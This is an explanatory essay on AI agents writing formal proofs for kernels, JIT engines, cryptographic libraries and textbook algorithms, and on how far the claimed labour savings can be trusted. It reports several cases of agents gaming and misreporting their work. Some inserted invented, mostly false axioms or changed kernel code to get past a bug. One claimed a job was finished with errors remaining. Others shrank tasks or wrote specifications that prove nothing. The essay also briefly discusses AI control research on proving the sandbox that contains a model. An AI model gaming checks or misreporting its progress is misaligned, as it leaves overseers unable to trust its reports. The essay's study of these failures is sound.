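xv6 is a teaching kernel that Kaashoek helped to write. Its 6,657 lines compile to 8,725 machine instructions. The proof is about those instructions, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

If a user types `echo hello world`, the theorem allows the system to print only "hello world" or one of a listed set of errors, such as the shell failing to start because memory has run out. The theorem covers any sequence of commands built from a handful of small programs, including commands that write to files or pass their output to one another. It also covers files that persist across power failures. If the user types something that overwrites the shell's own program file, the theorem no longer restricts the console output, but the kernel's internal invariants still hold. The user can also run an unverified program in a sandbox. That program can print anything until the next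 reboot, but it cannot change any files except those it received already open.

Eight processors running at once can interleave their steps in far too many ways to examine one by one. Kaashoek and Zeldovich therefore use separation logic, in which a proof may use a piece of memory only if it owns that piece. For example, a lock might protect a counter that several processors increment. While the lock is free, it owns the counter. A function that acquires the lock receives ownership, so its proof can treat the increment as if no other processor existed. The function must return ownership when it releases the lock. A general theorem shows that if every function, interrupt handler and device follows these rules, the whole system is safe under every interleaving. Each function has its own specification and proof, so many agents can work at the same time.

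The theorem does not cover liveness, so a kernel that stops responding would not violate it. It also does not cover non-interference, so one process might learn another's secrets, which seL4's confidentiality proof rules out. There are two smaller gaps. The kernel may still halt when it runs out of certain internal resources, and the model of shared memory allows fewer reorderings than the RISC-V standard does.

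To understand what the theorem means, a person needs to read about 4,600 lines of definitions and the 21,000-line RISC-V model, out of a development of 1.6 million lines.

### What the xv6 proof found

The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, ten in the kernel and one in grep. One kernel bug is a race between two processes that delete files. When process A deletes a file, the kernel marks the file's on-disk record as free, releases one lock, and then takes another to drop A's reference to the in-memory copy. Before the kernel takes the second lock, process B can create a new file, receive the same record, and delete its file too. The kernel doesn't free the record for B because A's reference still exists, and A has already passed the step that would free it. The record stays lost until the next reboot.

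Another bug could not appear in the emulator used to test xv6. The boot code did not switch on a processor feature that records which pages of memory programs have used. The emulator starts with the feature on, but under the RISC-V specification it starts off. On hardware that follows the specification, the kernel would have received traps it did not handle.

A third bug surfaced only when agents tried to combine finished proofs. User programs and the kernel's print routine wrote to the serial port under different locks. Each routine had a valid proof, but both proofs assumed ownership of the port, so the combined theorem could not be proved.

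Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed little else in the kernel. They removed a debugging feature for students and some redundant checks, and they made process numbers safe against overflow. Otherwise they made the proof fit the code, whereas some earlier teams had redesigned their kernels to make verification easier.

### SafeJIT: an engine that cannot crash

A just-in-time (JIT) compiler translates a program into machine code while the program runs. JavaScript programs don't declare types, so an engine such as the one in a web browser records which types each operation receives and compiles code on the assumption that the pattern will continue. If an addition has only received small integers, the compiler produces an integer addition preceded by a type check. If the check fails, the program falls back to a slower interpreter. If the compiler wrongly removes the check, an attacker's program may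 be able to treat a number as the address of an object, a common first step in attacks on browsers.

SafeJIT has such a compiler in its engine for a subset of JavaScript. Ebner's theorem is that the finished executable never crashes in a model of a Linux process, whatever program, command-line options or files it receives. Crashing includes running an illegal instruction, touching memory without permission, and making a malformed system call. The theorem has two versions, one for RISC-V and one for x86-64, the processor family in most PCs.

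The machine code is hard to verify because it doesn't exist until the engine runs, and it depends on input that an attacker chooses. So agents wrote a model of the JIT compiler in Lean and proved that all code the model can produce is safe to run. They then proved that the real compiler in the executable writes exactly the code that the model produces.

This is a safety property and much weaker than functional correctness. The engine could compute wrong answers or run forever without violating it. The theorem also allows the engine to write to the wrong object in memory, as long as the process has permission to write there. Ebner says invariants inside the proof rule out this kind of corruption, but they are not part of the theorem, so a reader who checks only the statement does not get that assurance.

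The theorem would also hold for an engine whose compiler never produced any code. Ebner addresses this with benchmarks, in which the compiled code ran 2 to 25 times faster than the interpreter.

Two bugs survived the first complete proof because the model of Linux contained the same optimistic assumptions as the engine. The agent that wrote the proofs had also written that model. A processor can keep old instructions in a cache after a program writes new ones, so the engine has to call Linux to clear the cache. The engine did not handle the case where this call fails, and the model had no instruction cache at all. The engine also stores memory addresses in 48 bits, while some RISC-V systems can allocate memory at longer addresses, and the model allowed only short ones. Ebner asked an agent based on a different AI model to assess the safety claim, and it pointed out both assumptions within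 minutes. Once the model of Linux was realistic, the old proofs failed at the code that needed fixing.

### From an application to a chip design

Hickey directed five long-running agents on consumer subscriptions for 37 days. Most of that time went to number theory, where the agents produced over 320,000 lines of Lean. The last seven days went to a software and hardware stack, which consists of a compiler for a small language, a program that switches between tasks, and a processor design that he submitted to Tiny Tapeout, a service that manufactures many small designs together. The stack's proofs, compiler and tools come to about 22,000 lines of Lean.

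Different tools check different links between the layers:

| Link | What checks it |
|---|---|
| Source program to machine instructions | Lean proofs about the compiler's control constructs |
| Hardware specification to generated circuit blocks | Lean |
| Generated blocks to the Verilog (hardware description code) that the chip tools read | An automatic solver that compares the two |
| That Verilog to the final network of logic gates | The same kind of solver |
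| Design to physical chip | Nothing yet; delivery is due in May 2027 |

The solver checks are ordinary practice in chip design, but Lean's kernel does not recheck their results.

The Lean proofs also cover only part of the chip. In the first submission, 288 of the 902 flip-flops (cells that store one bit each) came from blocks that Lean had generated from proved designs. In Hickey's final submission, a revised design, such blocks account for 1,443 of 11,212 logic cells, or 12.9%. Agents wrote the Verilog for most of the rest, including the core of the processor. Checking that the gates match this Verilog does not show that the Verilog describes a correct processor, so "verified from application to silicon" would be an overstatement. The project shows that one person can connect every layer, with strong proofs for some links and weaker checks for others.

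### The effort logs

All three projects recorded what the people and the agents did. Hickey took measurements only for the last 4.9 days, which largely overlap with the week he spent on the stack.

| | xv6 | SafeJIT | Chip project, metered window |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Elapsed time | 102 days | 29 days | 4.9 days |
| Prompts typed by people | 6,058 | 182 | — |
| Length of the prompts | 160,000 words | 17,000 characters | — |
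| Agent time, summed over sessions | 2,153 hours | 196 hours | — |
| Input tokens | 174.3 billion | 8.4 billion | — |
| Output tokens | 235 million | 71 million | 28 million |

The xv6 figures are somewhat low because the coding tool deletes old transcripts, so about 9% of the sessions are missing. The two projects' agent hours are not comparable, because xv6's include waiting for Rocq to check proofs and SafeJIT's count only the time the model spent on requests.

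Kaashoek and Zeldovich paid less than $3,000 for subscriptions, or under two cents per million tokens, plus rent for several cloud machines. A buyer paying by the token would almost certainly have spent more. Providers discount cached input, which made up about 99% of what the agents read, but even at ten cents per million tokens the cached input alone would have cost about $17,000. The exact list price can't be calculated because the log doesn't separate the tokens used by the expensive models that planned the work from those used by the cheaper models that carried it out. Hickey declines to give a dollar cost because a subscription sets no price per request.

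If both xv6 researchers worked full time for 102 days, they spent about 0.56 person-years. On the same assumption, SafeJIT took 0.08 person-years and Hickey's whole project 0.10. The number of prompts and the length of the xv6 project don't show how many hours its researchers actually worked.

Hickey is the only one who measured hours. According to his transcripts, he worked 37 hours and 21 minutes during the metered 4.9 days, or about 7.7 hours a day including the weekend. He first estimated 44 hours, but then found that the transcripts also included instructions one agent had typed to another. At that rate, the seven days on the stack come to about 54 hours, some of which may have gone to the mathematics.

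He also tried to measure how much verification added to the cost of the work, but withdrew the resulting ratio the same day, after a second run changed it by a factor of 52.

These numbers leave out the developers' prior experience and the earlier work they reused. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have worked with colleagues on verified file systems in Rocq since at least 2015, and the xv6 file system proof follows a plan from one of those projects. Hickey, a former Caltech professor, spent about fifteen years on formal reasoning systems, and he says the study doesn't estimate what other people would achieve. Ebner, at Microsoft Research, took part of his framework from the xv6 project, reusing its configuration of the RISC-V model and some of its code.

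### Beside seL4, property by property

The table compares seL4 with the two projects that have a single theorem about a whole program.

| | seL4 | xv6 | SafeJIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code covered | The C code, and later the machine code | The compiled kernel and seven user programs | The compiled engine and the code it generates |
| Main guarantee | The kernel does only what its specification allows | The console shows only permitted output, and the kernel keeps its invariants | The process never crashes |
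| Secrecy between programs | Proved | Not proved | Does not apply |
| Processors | One | Eight | One |
| Interrupts | The kernel looks for them at a few points | They can arrive at any instruction | Left out |
| Hardware that translates memory addresses | Assumed to behave | Modeled in detail | Left out |
| Devices that write directly to memory | Left out | Modeled | Left out |
| File system and power failures | No file system in the kernel | Proved | Linux provides the files |
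| Person-years | 20.5, plus 8.5 for later proofs | About 0.56 | About 0.08 |

xv6 is harder than seL4 in several rows. Its proof covers hardware behavior that the seL4 team assumed, and it handles several processors. In other respects seL4 has the stronger result. Its specification describes every kernel operation for any program that might use it, and the security proofs build on that specification. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also wrote specifications for xv6's system calls, but their main theorem depends on them only as far as the seven user programs do. While proving the `echo` example, they found that many of these specifications were too weak to support the result and had to strengthen them one at a time. Specifications that none of the seven programs needs have not gone through that test.

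The effort spent on SafeJIT can't be compared with the effort spent on seL4, because never crashing is a much smaller claim than the one proved for seL4. It would be fairer to compare it with the work of proving that a kernel never performs an illegal operation, but the seL4 team did not record that work separately.

### Why the proofs grew while the labor shrank

The xv6 development has about 240 lines of proof text per line of code and SafeJIT has about 75, compared with 22 for seL4's kernel proofs. Part of the difference comes from what each count includes.

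| Count | Lines of proof text | Lines of code | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, design proof and code proof | 165,000 | 7,500 | 22 |
| xv6, everything | 1,597,000 | 6,657 | 240 |
| xv6, without files that tools generated | 1,266,000 | 6,657 | 190 |
| xv6, only the part about the kernel | 725,000 | 6,657 | 109 |
| SafeJIT, both processors | 485,000 | 6,476 | 75 |
| SafeJIT, RISC-V only | 221,000 | 5,413 | 41 |
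| SafeJIT, x86-64 only | 264,000 | 5,100 | 52 |

The figure of 240 includes 264,000 lines about user programs, but the 6,657 lines exclude those programs' code. The figure of 75 counts most of the C code once and its proof twice, because each processor needs its own proof. The ratios for a single processor are much lower.

Even the kernel-only figure for xv6 is five times seL4's. One reason is that the proof is about machine instructions, so it has to cover registers, address translation and interrupts, which a proof about C can leave out. Another is that Kaashoek and Zeldovich had agents write long proofs that spell out each step. People working in Rocq usually rely on powerful tactics that search for a proof, which keeps the text short but makes it slow to check. The step-by-step proofs check faster, and the tedium of writing them isn't a problem for agents. Proof length depends heavily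 on such choices. When an agent later translated the whole xv6 development into Lean, the result was about half as long and checked five times as fast.

When people write a proof, a longer one takes more labor because somebody has to type and maintain every line. Agents added about 12,400 lines per day to the xv6 development, not far below the 15,000 that the seL4 team wrote per person-year. Ebner found that for agents the difficulty of a proof matters much more than its size, and that scripts that made the work more mechanical helped more than efforts to shorten it. The proof of SafeJIT is long mostly because it has one lemma for each form of machine instruction and one for each kind of code the compiler can emit, and these lemmas are easy for an agent.

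Long proofs still slow the work, because agents have to wait for the checker after each change. Checking the whole xv6 development takes about 81 minutes on a 24-core machine.

### What the people did

Invariants were the largest part of the work on seL4, so it matters whether agents or people found them in these projects. For xv6, people supplied the important ones. Kaashoek and Zeldovich laid out the framework in detail and were heavily involved in the intermediate specifications. Their typical prompt was 13 words long and asked an agent to finish a particular proof. They used long prompts to settle design questions.

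The researchers found that agents were poor at inventing abstractions. In the file system, the agents stated everything in terms of the bytes in disk blocks, and the specifications became so long and fragile that the proofs stalled. The agents could finish after the researchers made them define files and directories as abstract objects first. Agents were also weak at deciding which function or lock should own which piece of memory, but they did the proofs well once people had settled that.

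When the researchers had not thought a problem through, an agent could spend days adding lemmas without getting closer to a proof. They would stop it, discard the work, and start again with a more precise goal. Three parts of the kernel took three attempts each. In one case, an agent had not noticed a bug and tried to get past it by changing the kernel's code and adding an axiom.

Several agents working together can help with design. One agent spent about two days revising a flawed plan for proving part of the file system. Two others then reviewed the plan, passing it back and forth about ten times in a few hours, and the first agent completed the proof in two hours.

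The most serious mistake was in a theorem meant to establish that files survive a power failure. It assumed that each reboot started with a fresh disk, so it did not cover files that were there before the reboot. The checker could not have caught this, because the theorem was true. An agent had noted the limitation in a long design document that the researchers had not read to the end. They learned of it when they asked the agents to archive the documents of finished projects.

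Ebner intervened much less. Of his 182 prompts, 68 told the agent to carry on and 14 asked it to merge its work. In another, on the fifth day, he wrote, "We don't seem to be using separation logic at all", and the agents had to move about 28,000 lines of proof to a different method. Lean had accepted the old proofs, so it took a specialist to see the problem. For the x86-64 version, he suggested writing all the specifications first. A coordinating agent then assigned the proofs to other agents, usually about six at a time, and they finished in three days.

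He had asked the agents to copy the xv6 approach, so much of the architecture already existed, and his small number of prompts does not show that agents can design a verification project by themselves. The agents could also change the engine to make it easier to verify, and they had to prove only safety. For example, the proof does not have to show that a value the compiler treats as an integer is one, because a wrong guess gives a wrong number but not a crash.

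Hickey met with his agents about once a day to make major decisions. He supervised the hardware and software stack more closely than the mathematics. Of the changes to the stack, 4.6% came during stretches of four hours or more when he sent the agents no messages, compared with 14.5% of the changes to the mathematics.

The code and proofs for xv6 and for Hickey's project are public, so anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the checkers. SafeJIT is partly an outside test of the xv6 method, because a different researcher applied the method to a different kind of program. Ebner planned to release the engine and its proofs but had not done so when he published his report. Until he does, readers have to rely on the report's account of both the theorem and the effort. An AI agent wrote the report at his direction, using the repository and the session logs.

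## How far the reported speed-ups can be trusted

Dividing seL4's 20.5 person-years by xv6's 0.56 gives a speed-up of 37. Other claims for AI-written proofs run to 200, 350 and nearly 8,000. All of them come from the same fraction:

speed-up = effort without AI ÷ effort with AI

A team can log its effort with AI, but it usually has to estimate how much effort the project would have taken by hand, because hardly anyone does a large verification twice. The speed-up figure of 37 assumes that a hand proof of xv6 would have taken as much effort as seL4's, although the two teams proved different theorems about different kernels.

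Effort figures for manual proofs and proofs made with AI also tend to cover different work. Totals for manual proofs often include everything a team did, such as building the frameworks for seL4 or inventing the method for IronFleet. Figures for AI often include only the work done after the tools were working and someone had written the specification. They may also leave out abandoned runs, the review of theorem statements, and the years the supervisor spent learning the field.

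Suppose people would need 2,000 hours to specify and verify a program by hand. With agents, an engineer spends 400 hours building tools, 100 on the specification and 10 supervising the proof. The speed-up is 200 if we count only the supervision, about 18 if we add the specification, and about 4 if we also add the tools. For a second project with the same tools, the speed-up would be about 18.

### A rate applied to the wrong lines

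The claimed 350-fold speed-up comes from lf-lean, in which Theorem Labs had agents translate all 1,276 statements of a Rocq textbook, *Logical Foundations*, into Lean and prove each translation faithful. A program derives each correctness theorem from the Rocq source, so nobody wrote a specification for each statement. The agent writes the Lean version, a converter translates it back into Rocq, and the agent proves there that it is equivalent to the original.

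Two data types count as equivalent if values can be converted from one to the other and back without loss. That test is too weak for theorems, because any two true statements would pass. For example, "1 = 1" would count as a translation of "this compiler is correct". The generated theorem therefore also requires the parts of the two statements to correspond.

The agents translated 1,237 statements, or 97%, without help. Six of the other 39 were hard and held up the remaining 33. A person solved those six in about 15 hours, and the agents then finished the rest. Theorem Labs estimates that the proofs would have taken 2.5 person-years by hand. At 2,080 working hours a year, that is 5,200 hours, or about 347 times the hours the person spent.

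The estimate of 2.5 person-years is based on the company's survey median of 2,558 lines per person-year. That rate counts lines of the program, not of the proof, but the post says it was applied to 215,000 lines of proof, which would give 84 person-years. The published figure fits only the 6,000 lines of Rocq statements. The table shows how much the estimate depends on which lines are counted.

| Lines counted | Lines | Lines per person-year | Person-years by hand | Speed-up over 15 hours |
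|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocq statements, survey median | 6,000 | 2,558 | 2.3 | 330 |
| Lean translation, survey median | 25,000 | 2,558 | 9.8 | 1,400 |
| Proof, rate of seL4's kernel proofs | 215,000 | 15,000 | 14 | 2,000 |
| Proof, survey median | 215,000 | 2,558 | 84 | 11,700 |

The last row misuses the rate. The seL4 row at least compares proof with proof, and by that comparison 350 seems too low. But agents wrote those 215,000 lines, and a person would probably have written fewer. The Lean translation is four times as long as the original, and the company thinks this is partly because its agents regenerated standard definitions instead of reusing them. If a person's proofs were a quarter as long, seL4's rate would give 3.6 person-years and a speed-up of about 500. Theorem Labs timed people on some of the translations but used its survey to estimate the labor for the proofs. Timing a Rocq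 expert on twenty of the proofs would have given better evidence than any row of this table.

The 15-hour figure is a bigger problem because it covers the six hard statements but leaves out the work of building the theorem generator, the grader and the agent harness, which the post credits to several of its 11 authors. If that work took, for illustration, half a person-year, the speed-up for this project would be about 5. The company argues that the tools will work on any Rocq code, which would spread the work of building them over many projects, but so far it has shown them on one textbook.

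### Machine hours against human months

In calculating its speed-up, Theorem Labs counted human hours for the work done with AI, while *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) counts machine hours. In that paper, agents write a distributed key-value store, a simple database with copies on several machines, and its Rocq proof from a specification of what clients may observe. For example, under "read your writes", a client that stores a value and then reads it must get that value or a newer one.

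IDS develops the code and the proof together. Rocq accepts a file with placeholders for missing proofs, so IDS's agents can test a half-finished design and drop it if the proof stalls. This happened with causal consistency, which requires that a client who sees an update can also see everything the update depended on. The agents first stored each machine's state as one large object, and the proof got stuck. After they gave each key its own small table, the proof split into one manageable case per key.

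IDS met all seven specifications, taking an average of 6.8 hours and $106 for each. Agarwal and colleagues call this roughly 200 times faster than expert effort in their abstract, but they have a human time to compare with for only one specification, the causal consistency of Chapar, a key-value store that researchers verified by hand in 2016. IDS took 10 hours, and they cite 9 to 12 months of expert effort for the original. That is 1,560 to 2,080 working hours, so IDS was 156 to 208 times faster. The other six specifications are new, and nobody has recorded how long it would take to prove them by hand.

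People did no work during the runs. If the AI's time were measured in human hours, as it is for lf-lean, the speed-up for the runs alone would be infinite. But the researchers and an expert had already written the new specifications, 1,018 lines of Rocq, and built the system. Agarwal and colleagues call specification the largest open problem. They also had to guard against implementations that satisfied the theorem trivially. In a trial without the system's audit step, an agent produced a store that never accepted a write.

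The comparison with other agents is more reliable. Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 had the same prompt and budget, with three runs at each of the seven specifications, and each agent met two. On those two, IDS was 1.6 times faster and 17% cheaper. These figures come from logs on both sides, but they compare one AI system with another.

The estimate for the Navier–Stokes proof depends even more on its assumptions. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had settled a long-standing question about these equations, which describe how fluids flow, and published a Lean version of the proof. Cook, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimated what that version would have cost by hand:

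166 pages × 40 hours per page × 20 = 132,800 hours

The speed-up of about 7,800 compares the 17 hours OpenAI's agents took with an estimate of human labor. That estimate uses 40 hours per page, a 2005 rule of thumb for undergraduate textbooks, multiplied by 20, which is Cook's assumption about how much harder a research paper is. Without the factor of 20, the speed-up falls to 390.

The 17 hours are elapsed time, which depends on how many agents run at once, so money would be a fairer basis for comparison. An unsourced reader comment under Cook's post puts the computing cost at $1 million to $2 million, equivalent to about 10,000 hours of a mathematician's time. If that is right, OpenAI's version cost about 13 times less than Cook's estimate for the hand proof. Without the factor of 20 in that estimate, the hand proof would have taken 6,640 hours and cost less than OpenAI's version.

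### Work done before the clock starts

In the autumn of 2026, Inc. Russia reported that an AI tool had verified the Signal messenger's protocol in half a day for less than $500, a job that had taken three people five months. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the story, makes the narrower claim that the tool verified Curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library that Signal uses, in 11.4 hours for $466.99. The proof covers functional correctness but not the protocol's security or timing leaks.

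Three people working for five months is at most 15 person-months, or 2,600 hours, which would make the speed-up about 230. Sun and colleagues do not make this calculation. They note that the five months are calendar time, not measured hours, and that they started counting late. By then people had supplied the specifications of the library's public functions, a trusted collection of arithmetic facts, the vocabulary for stating properties, and the list of targets and the order in which to prove them. The agents wrote the internal specifications and all the proofs.

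The $467 also excludes an earlier campaign of 24 runs on the same library, which cost $1,452. The agents' task was easier then, because they had all the specifications and only had to fill in 1,178 missing proofs. They reported 97.1% success. An audit found that 11 of the proofs rested on axioms the agent had invented, ten of them false, and that five others had broken proofs elsewhere in the library. The prompt had forbidden both, but no program enforced the rules.

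Sun and colleagues then built automatic checks that reject new axioms, changed specifications and broken neighboring modules. The later run used these checks and succeeded. Running the same model without the checks or the rest of the system cost $1,117, and the model reported that the job was finished when seven errors remained. The cost of the successful run should therefore include the earlier failed campaign, which brings the total to about $1,900, still little beside three salaries. That total excludes the researchers' time, which probably cost more.

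The system was also tuned on the library it was tested on. To test it on new code, Sun and colleagues wrote a specification for an implementation of ChaCha20, a standard cipher, and had the system verify the code against it. The verification took 15 minutes and cost $4.14. That code has only 13 verified items, compared with about 2,000 in the larger library, so this test doesn't show how the system would do on an unfamiliar library of that size.

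Costs per line of code are also hard to compare. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) estimates a few dollars per line of Rust, roughly a hundredth of seL4's $362 per line. But its estimate covers verification by the model, while seL4's figure covers the salaries of the people who designed, built and proved a kernel. The paper compares three models on seven hard proofs by the average cost of successful runs only, so a model that often failed could still look cheap. It also warns that people must still read the theorem statements carefully. The cost should include that time.

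In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its agents had proved key security properties of the Signal protocol's compiled code in four weeks, and contrasted this with the years such work takes expert teams. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), the company said that nobody had verified the implementation of such a widely deployed protocol before, by any method. If so, the comparison with years must be based on work on other software. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that DeepMind did not disclose the cost and said that earlier verification by the Signal Foundation had helped.

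Human experts reviewed every specification, and the agents flagged 1% of the codebase for people to check. If that means 1% of the 6.5 million lines of Lean, people had about 65,000 lines to check, which would take a long time. Comparisons with older projects also get distorted as they are repeated. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that seL4 "purportedly took twenty years to prove", but the original figure was twenty person-years.

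### Where each side of the fraction comes from

The table grades the evidence for both sides of each comparison. "Logged" means the researchers recorded the figure as the work happened. A company claim is a figure for which outsiders have not seen the records.

| Comparison | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| xv6 and seL4, 37× | Logged calendar time, with full-time work assumed | Rough records of a different kernel |
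| lf-lean, 350× | Company claim, hard statements only | Estimated from a survey median |
| IDS, about 200× | Logged machine hours, one specification | Cited range of months |
| Curve25519-dalek, 11.4 hours against five months | Logged machine hours and cost | Developers' report of calendar time |
| Signal protocol, four weeks against years | Company claim | Company claim, no hand-made version |
| Navier–Stokes, 7,800× | Company claim, machine hours | Estimated, with an assumed factor of 20 |

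No row in the table gives measured human hours both with and without AI for the same task. Logged figures show that the computing needed to write proofs now costs hundreds of dollars for some substantial systems, and that agents finish in hours or days. They don't include the remaining human hours, which a labor speed-up should measure.

Some of the people publishing these figures also sell verification. Theorem Labs' post ends with a notice that it is hiring. Sun and her co-author Clark Barrett list an affiliation with &Truth, a startup Barrett co-founded. Metz, in the *New York Times*, describes &Truth and its competitors as building systems that could verify software in "hours or days" instead of years, which is a goal rather than a measured result. A commercial interest doesn't make a log wrong, and Sun's paper is unusually open about its failures, but it is a reason to discount estimates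 that outsiders can't check.

### One agent doing the same job two ways

A better design measures both sides of the comparison. In *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development*, Rinard (2026) had one agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, build three compiler optimizations in Lean, each in two versions. In one version, the agent proved the optimization correct for every program. In the other, the optimization is unverified, but on every run it produces a certificate recording how the optimized program corresponds to the original, and a verified checker examines that certificate, much as Leroy's checkers do for register allocation in CompCert. Rinard supervised both versions.

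The optimizations remove code that can never run and assignments whose values the program never reads, and they compute constant values in advance. Active time is the time the agent spent thinking or interacting with Rinard.

| Optimization | Active time, checked each run | Active time, fully verified | Tokens, checked (millions) | Tokens, verified (millions) | Prompts, checked | Prompts, verified |
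|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachable code | 0:18 | 5:58 | 0.49 | 12.27 | 1 | 21 |
| Unreachable code and dead assignments | 1:05 | 8:11 | 1.86 | 16.35 | 7 | 37 |
| Constants | 1:10 | 9:40 | 1.75 | 17.86 | 15 | 59 |

Full verification took 8 to 20 times as much active time and 9 to 25 times as many tokens as the checker-based approach. These ratios leave out the work Rinard did to extend the checker, which required new proofs. Including it lowers them to between 3.5 and 4.3. Rinard treats the extensions as shared infrastructure because later optimizations can use them. The checker already existed, and neither set of ratios includes the work of building it.

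Checking the optimizations instead of verifying them reduced the number of prompts by less than it reduced token use. Rinard typed 117 prompts for the verified versions and 23 for the checked ones, a ratio of 5, or 2.5 if the checker's 24 prompts are included. The token ratio over all three optimizations is 11.

The agent kept making the verified task smaller, which would not have been apparent from the logs alone. It replaced dead assignments with instructions that do nothing instead of deleting them, which would have complicated the proof. It handled only three of nine kinds of assignment, and at one point it treated an assignment as dead only if the program never read the assigned variable anywhere. Rinard had it remove most of these limits over several sessions. A supervisor who accepted the early versions would have recorded a shorter project time, but for a weaker compiler.

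The agent also chose slower algorithms that were easier to verify. On the benchmark that takes longest to compile, the verified constant optimization ran almost ten times slower than the unverified version, even counting the time the unverified version spends on its certificate and check. On small programs the verified version was faster because it needs no check.

The experiment has one supervisor, one agent and three fairly simple optimizations. Rinard always built the checked version first, so he and the agent may have learned things that made the verified version easier. He expects a wider gap for harder optimizations such as register allocation. Both sides of the comparison come from logs, but it doesn't measure how much labor AI saves over people.

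### Counting tokens instead of people

A proof engineer has proposed a measure that needs no human baseline. The "verification burden" is the effort of proving a program correct divided by the effort of writing it with minimal testing. If an agent uses 100 tokens to write a function and 1,000 to prove it, the burden is 10. The factor of five comparing seL4's verification effort with ordinary engineering is the same ratio for human work, except that the figure for ordinary engineering is an estimate.

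A researcher can measure the proof burden by fixing the model and tools, having one agent write the program and another prove it correct, and logging the tokens each uses. The log should include failed attempts and the spread across tasks, because an average can hide a few proofs that took far more tokens than the rest. Most published benchmarks already run the two steps separately but don't report tokens for each.

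The proof burden matters for AI safety because the people checking a model would have to supply the computing for the proofs. Research on AI control looks for ways to use a powerful model safely even if it may be working against its developers. Researchers usually assume that the defenders have less computing power than the model they are checking. If proving a program correct takes ten times as much computing as writing it, defenders who had to prove everything the model wrote would need more computing than the model. They could prove only a few critical parts, such as the sandbox that contains the model, and could use the burden to work out how many.

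Rinard's logs give a rough estimate of the burden if we count the tokens used for the checked version as writing the optimization and the additional tokens used for the verified version as proof. The burden is then 24 for unreachable code, 8 for the combined optimization and 9 for constants. The true burden is probably somewhat higher, because the checked versions also had to generate certificates, which ordinary optimizations don't. The engineer behind the proposal expects the burden to vary by a factor of 3 to 10 within one kind of software and 10 to 100 between kinds, but bases this on intuition and toy problems.

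Tokens are not a perfectly stable unit either. Rinard's table counts new tokens, but for the verified constant optimization the agent also read 676 million tokens from its stored conversation, 38 times the number of new ones. Providers charge much less for these, so a burden in dollars would differ from one in new tokens. A single run is also weak evidence, as Hickey found with the ratio he withdrew for his chip project. Systems such as IDS write code and proof together, so their token use can't be cleanly divided between the two. The burden also counts only what the agents use, so the hours people spend writing and reviewing specifications would have to be logged separately.

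## Writing and checking the specification

Agents can now write the proofs for some substantial systems for a few hundred dollars, but someone still has to write the specification, or read an agent's and decide whether it is right. A proof checker can't make that decision because it checks only whether the program is proved to meet the specification, not whether the specification describes what people wanted from the software. If the specification for a sort requires only ordered output, for example, the checker will accept a program that fills the array with zeros.

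### How a true theorem can be worth little

Hillel Wayne's *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* examines an Alloy specification that an AI wrote for a beginner's project. Alloy is a modeling language whose tool searches for counterexamples. The specification says that a computer may import a snapshot of data exactly when the policy allows unsigned imports or the snapshot has a signature. It then asserts that if the policy forbids unsigned imports and the snapshot has no signature, the computer may not import it. The assertion only restates the definition in negative form, so Alloy will never find a counterexample, whatever the real software does.

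A theorem is also empty if nothing can meet its assumptions. "If a list has more than five elements and fewer than three, the program sorts it" is true of every program. The usual check is to prove that at least one ordinary input meets the assumptions, or to run the software and see it do something useful, as Kaashoek and Zeldovich did with xv6.

Sometimes the theorems are sound but don't cover the code that fails. The blog post *who watches the watchers* describes a crash in lean-zip, a compression library with proofs that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. The header of a 156-byte ZIP file can list the size of its contents as several exabytes. lean-zip tries to allocate that much memory and crashes, while the ordinary unzip program first compares the number with the size of the file. The module that reads these headers had no theorems.

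Experts make mistakes in specifications too. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports an error in libcrux, a cryptographic library from the verification company Cryspen. The library's formal specification of ML-KEM, a standard key-exchange method designed to resist quantum computers, computed a different function from the one in the standard, so a complete proof would have shown that the code matched the wrong function. Cryspen's chief research scientist had added the file in August 2024. Nothing exposed the mismatch because the project had a placeholder instead of a proof connecting the code to the specification, although its status page listed that part as verified. Symbolic Software is a rival consultancy in a dispute with Cryspen, but it cites the commit, so readers can check the claim.

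### A dozen reviews for one algorithm

Swamy's *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* gives an unusually detailed account of how much reading a specification can require. Swamy, a Microsoft researcher, had agents running Claude Opus 4.6 verify 52 algorithms and data structures from a standard textbook. He wrote no code, specifications or proofs. In about a month of part-time supervision, the agents produced more than 100,000 lines in F* and Pulse, F*'s language for programs that modify memory. People have to read only the specifications, which total roughly 5,000 lines, or about a hundred per algorithm.

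One of the algorithms is Dijkstra's, which finds the shortest route from a starting point to every other point in a network. The agent's first version of the theorem required only that the distance from the starting point to itself be at most zero, so the program could have returned any number for every other point. A later version required each computed distance to be at most the true one. An array of zeros would have met that requirement, because true distances are never negative here.

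Another version ended with an extra loop that tested whether the distances were consistent with one another and recorded the answer in a flag. The theorem guaranteed consistency only when the flag was true. Swamy suspects that the agent was imitating a different algorithm from the same chapter. He had already had other agents review the specifications several times, and none of them noticed the problem.

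The final theorem requires each distance to equal the result of a reference function. The reference function is a program and could be wrong, so the agent also proved that it has the properties a reader would expect. If the function gives a finite distance, no route is shorter, so the value isn't too high, and some route has exactly that length, so it isn't too low. If the function gives "infinity", no route exists. A reviewer still has to read the definitions of a route and its length, but doesn't have to work out how the reference function computes its answer.

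The claim about running time needed the same scrutiny. Swamy asked the agents to count steps with a counter that exists only in the proof. At first they added one large number to the counter at the end of the program, which proves nothing about how long the program takes. The final version counts each pass through the main loops but omits the steps taken inside standard library calls, which readers can learn only from the code.

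Swamy gave specific feedback on the Dijkstra specification about a dozen times. Many of the other algorithms were still under review when he published. An AI compiled his catalog of what each theorem proves, and he warns that the quality varies a lot. He thinks it might have been better to settle all the specifications before having the agents write the code and proofs.

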